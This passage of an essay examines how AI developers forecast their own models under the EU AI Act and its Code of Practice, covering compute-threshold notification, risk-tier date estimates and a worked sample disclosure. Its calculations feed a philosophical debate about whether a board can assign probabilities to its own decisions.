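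Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to verify the figures, so that competitors can trust a company that says it is slowing down. If audits made cheating impossible, the 0.45 in the example would fall only to 0.42. Audits would help much more if B was reluctant to sign because it distrusted A. If they also raised the chance that B would sign from 0.5 to 0.8, the result would be 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.17.

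The laboratories would also have to agree on what to measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI's does, which lowers its loss per token. A limit of 0.70 per token would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI, even if their models predicted text equally well. OpenAI's employees answered that this is easy to correct. It probably is, if both companies test their models on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But Anthropic would have to ask for the correction, and each company has a reason to favour the formula that lets it continue longest.

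A joint limit also covers only those who sign it. Stein-Perlman expects that if developers keep improving their methods during a halt and China steals those methods, the developers will probably end the halt at once. Before signing, a director should therefore estimate how likely she is to abandon the limit later, an estimate that even the strict thesis allows her to make. If she expects to abandon it within months, the limit may gain her little more than a larger stock of methods for others to steal.

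## European rules that ask developers to forecast their own models

OpenAI chose to publish its forecasts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to tell a regulator once they know that training a model will take more than a certain amount of computing power, so they have to report some models before they finish training them. Developers who sign a voluntary code that accompanies the Act also estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now.

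### Reporting a model before its training ends

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, poses *systemic risk* if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A systemic risk is a danger that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will.

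That text incorporates the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from 2026, and marks each passage they changed. It marks none in Article 52, so the duty to notify has not changed. The amendments eased some other duties. For example, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that companies with generative AI systems already on the market by August 2026 had until December to add machine-readable watermarks.

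The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can know the total before training ends. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since a company plans a large run and allocates chips to it in advance, the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the run starts. One method uses the formula

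C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum it achieves on average.

Suppose the director's large run would use 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. The total is then

10⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵,

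which is over the threshold. A small run with a tenth of the chips would take 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under it. If she chooses the large run, she has to send the Commission her figure and explain how she estimated it. The figure should be accurate to within 30%, in her best judgement. If she chooses the small run, she doesn't have to notify anyone, but she should keep checking whether the total will cross the threshold after all.

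To make the estimate, the developer has to predict only how well the chips will work, because she decides how many to use and for how long. Her notification is therefore mostly a statement of what she intends to do, like OpenAI's statement that it would work on an automated research intern.

Levi and Spohn would not object to this, because the director has already chosen the run. The wording of the guidelines could still cause a problem, since a notification may be due when the developer can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". An outsider who gives the large run a probability of 0.6 might think it meets this standard. On Levi's and Spohn's view, a director who is still choosing between the runs would have no probability to compare with it. But the Commission ties the estimate to the planning of a run, and a director has usually chosen by the time she has reserved the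 chips.

Later stages of training can push a model over the threshold, because the total covers all the computing power that contributes to the model's abilities. If a model writes 100 training examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something don't count. Suppose the director has ordered a pretraining run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and is still deciding whether to add 1 × 10²⁴ or 4 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning. The total will be either 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²⁵, and only the second is over the threshold. She can calculate both totals now, but she won't know whether she has to notify the Commission until she chooses between them.

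The notification gives the Commission little idea of what the model will be able to do. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. Tens of models were likely to exceed it within months.

A developer that wants an exemption does have to discuss its model's abilities. It can argue that the model will not match the most advanced models even though its training crosses the threshold. The European Commission asks for test results or forecasts of them as evidence, for instance forecasts from scaling laws like those OpenAI used for GPT-4. It does not accept the argument that existing or planned safety measures will remove the risk.

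### Estimating when a model will reach a new risk tier

The second set of forecasts comes from a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

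The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks in particular. A model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out large cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale, or its developers could lose control of it. For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safety measures each tier would require.

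For each of these risks, the signatory then estimates when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made jointly with other developers. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

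The wording refers to having such a model, not releasing it, so a company apparently can't put off the date by keeping the model private. It can put off the date by training a smaller model or starting later. The estimate therefore depends on which run the company chooses and how the resulting model turns out.

The crowding-out thesis treats a range of dates differently from a probability distribution over them. Suppose the large run would probably produce a model in the next tier in 2027, and the small run would not lead to one before 2029. The director can give a range of 2027 to 2029 and explain that the date depends on which run she chooses. Levi and Spohn could accept this, because each end of the range is a forecast conditional on one of the runs. To give a probability distribution over the dates, she would have to assign a probability to choosing each run, and those probabilities are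 option-credences.

The forecast can also change the decision. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they have to act beforehand, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. A company that delays training to finish its safeguards may miss its predicted date, but, as with Pachocki's warning, that wouldn't make it a bad forecast.

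Signatories also have to review these documents at least once a year after releasing a model, taking into account how they expect to develop models over the next 12 months. They have to record any changes and the reasons for them. A company could still redefine a tier so that its new model falls below it, but it would have to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. OpenAI did not have to give such an explanation when its description of a research intern changed.

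Another part of the chapter comes closer to separating plans from predictions. Before releasing a model, a signatory describes the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how later models may differ in what they can do. The chapter requires only a high-level description, and the AI Office is to understand that information about future plans is "subject to change". A company can satisfy this part without saying which abilities would follow from which plan.

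### What the public can see of the answers

The largest signatories have all published documents about how they manage such risks, but not all wrote them with the Code in mind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the versions in use that November included OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May. Both predate the final Code, which came out in July. xAI's Risk Management Framework followed in August, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in September.

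A public framework may also differ from the one the AI Office receives. Signatories give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. The likely date of a company's next big advance could well count as sensitive, since competitors could use it to guess when the company will train its next model. If a public framework contains no date, the company may still have given one to the Office.

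OpenAI has published dates for automated research, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. But those dates are for a kind of AI worker, and an outsider can't tell which risk tier such a worker would belong to.

Companies can use a template by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and has a separate section for estimates of when their models will reach higher tiers.

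### A sample answer

A laboratory could meet the requirement without predicting its own decision. For the risk of cyberattacks, an imaginary one might write:

> Our most capable model has reached tier 2. A model exceeds tier 2 if it breaks into our hardened test network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. We plan to start a large training run (3.5 × 10²⁵ operations) in February 2027, but our board will decide in January and is also considering the same run in August or a small run (3.5 × 10²⁴ operations) in February. With the large run in February, we estimate a 0.30 chance of having a model that exceeds tier 2 by 30 June 2027 and a 0.70 chance by 31 December 2027. The chances for the same dates are 0.05 and 0.35 with the large run in August, and 0.10 and 0.20 with the small run in February. We extrapolated these figures from smaller models, which succeed in about one attempt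 in fifty, and assumed that our training methods improve as fast as they did last year. If they improve twice as fast, the figures for December could be much too low. We will wait until August if our new monitoring system fails its tests in January, and we will choose the small run if our supplier delivers fewer than 6,000 of the 10,000 chips. We will send the AI Office a new estimate if either happens.

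The AI Office can work out an outright forecast from this table by adding its own view of the board. Suppose an official gives the three plans probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, in the order of the table. Her forecast for the end of December is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48,

and the same calculation gives 0.19 for the end of June.

### If the regulator demanded a single probability

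Suppose the AI Office instead insisted in December 2026 that the laboratory give one probability of exceeding tier 2 by the end of 2027. Levi and Spohn would object that the board can't supply it before the January meeting. Given the figures in the table, an answer of 0.48 would commit the board to a probability between 0.37 and 0.56 for the large run in February.

A demand for more dates would make things worse. If the board also answered 0.19 for June, anyone with the table could write down three equations, with x, y and z as the probabilities of the three plans:

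x + y + z = 1,

0.30x + 0.05y + 0.10z = 0.19,

0.70x + 0.35y + 0.20z = 0.48.

The only solution is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. So a complete probability distribution over dates, which the Code permits, can reveal the exact probability the board assigns to choosing each plan. Even a board that rejects the crowding-out thesis might not want to put those probabilities in writing.

Levi and Spohn would let the board answer in January, when it could copy the figure for the plan it had chosen. They could also let someone else answer in December. A signatory can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by putting a manager, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products in charge of monitoring risks. If she has no say in the choice of run, she can give an outright forecast as an insider. But the Code makes her a member of the company's executive management, which may be the body that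 chooses. In that case, Levi and Spohn would say that she could forecast her colleagues' votes but not her own.

Hájek would not object to asking the board in December, since its members have at least as much evidence as the official does. A critic of the thesis could still object to the regulator asking for only one number. Suppose the board answers 0.48 in December and 0.63 two weeks later. It may have learned that the model is likely to be more capable. Or it may have dropped the small run and become 80% confident of starting the large one in February, since 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.63. The Office should ask about the new test results in the first case, and about whether the safeguards will be ready by the spring in the second.

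The single number would also include any mistake the board makes in predicting its own conduct. If its members resemble the students who overestimated how many of them would buy a daffodil, they may be too confident that they would wait until August if the monitoring system failed. With the table, the official can use her own estimate of what the board would do and keep the board's forecasts about the model. A critic would therefore want the laboratory to send both the table and the probability it assigns to each plan.
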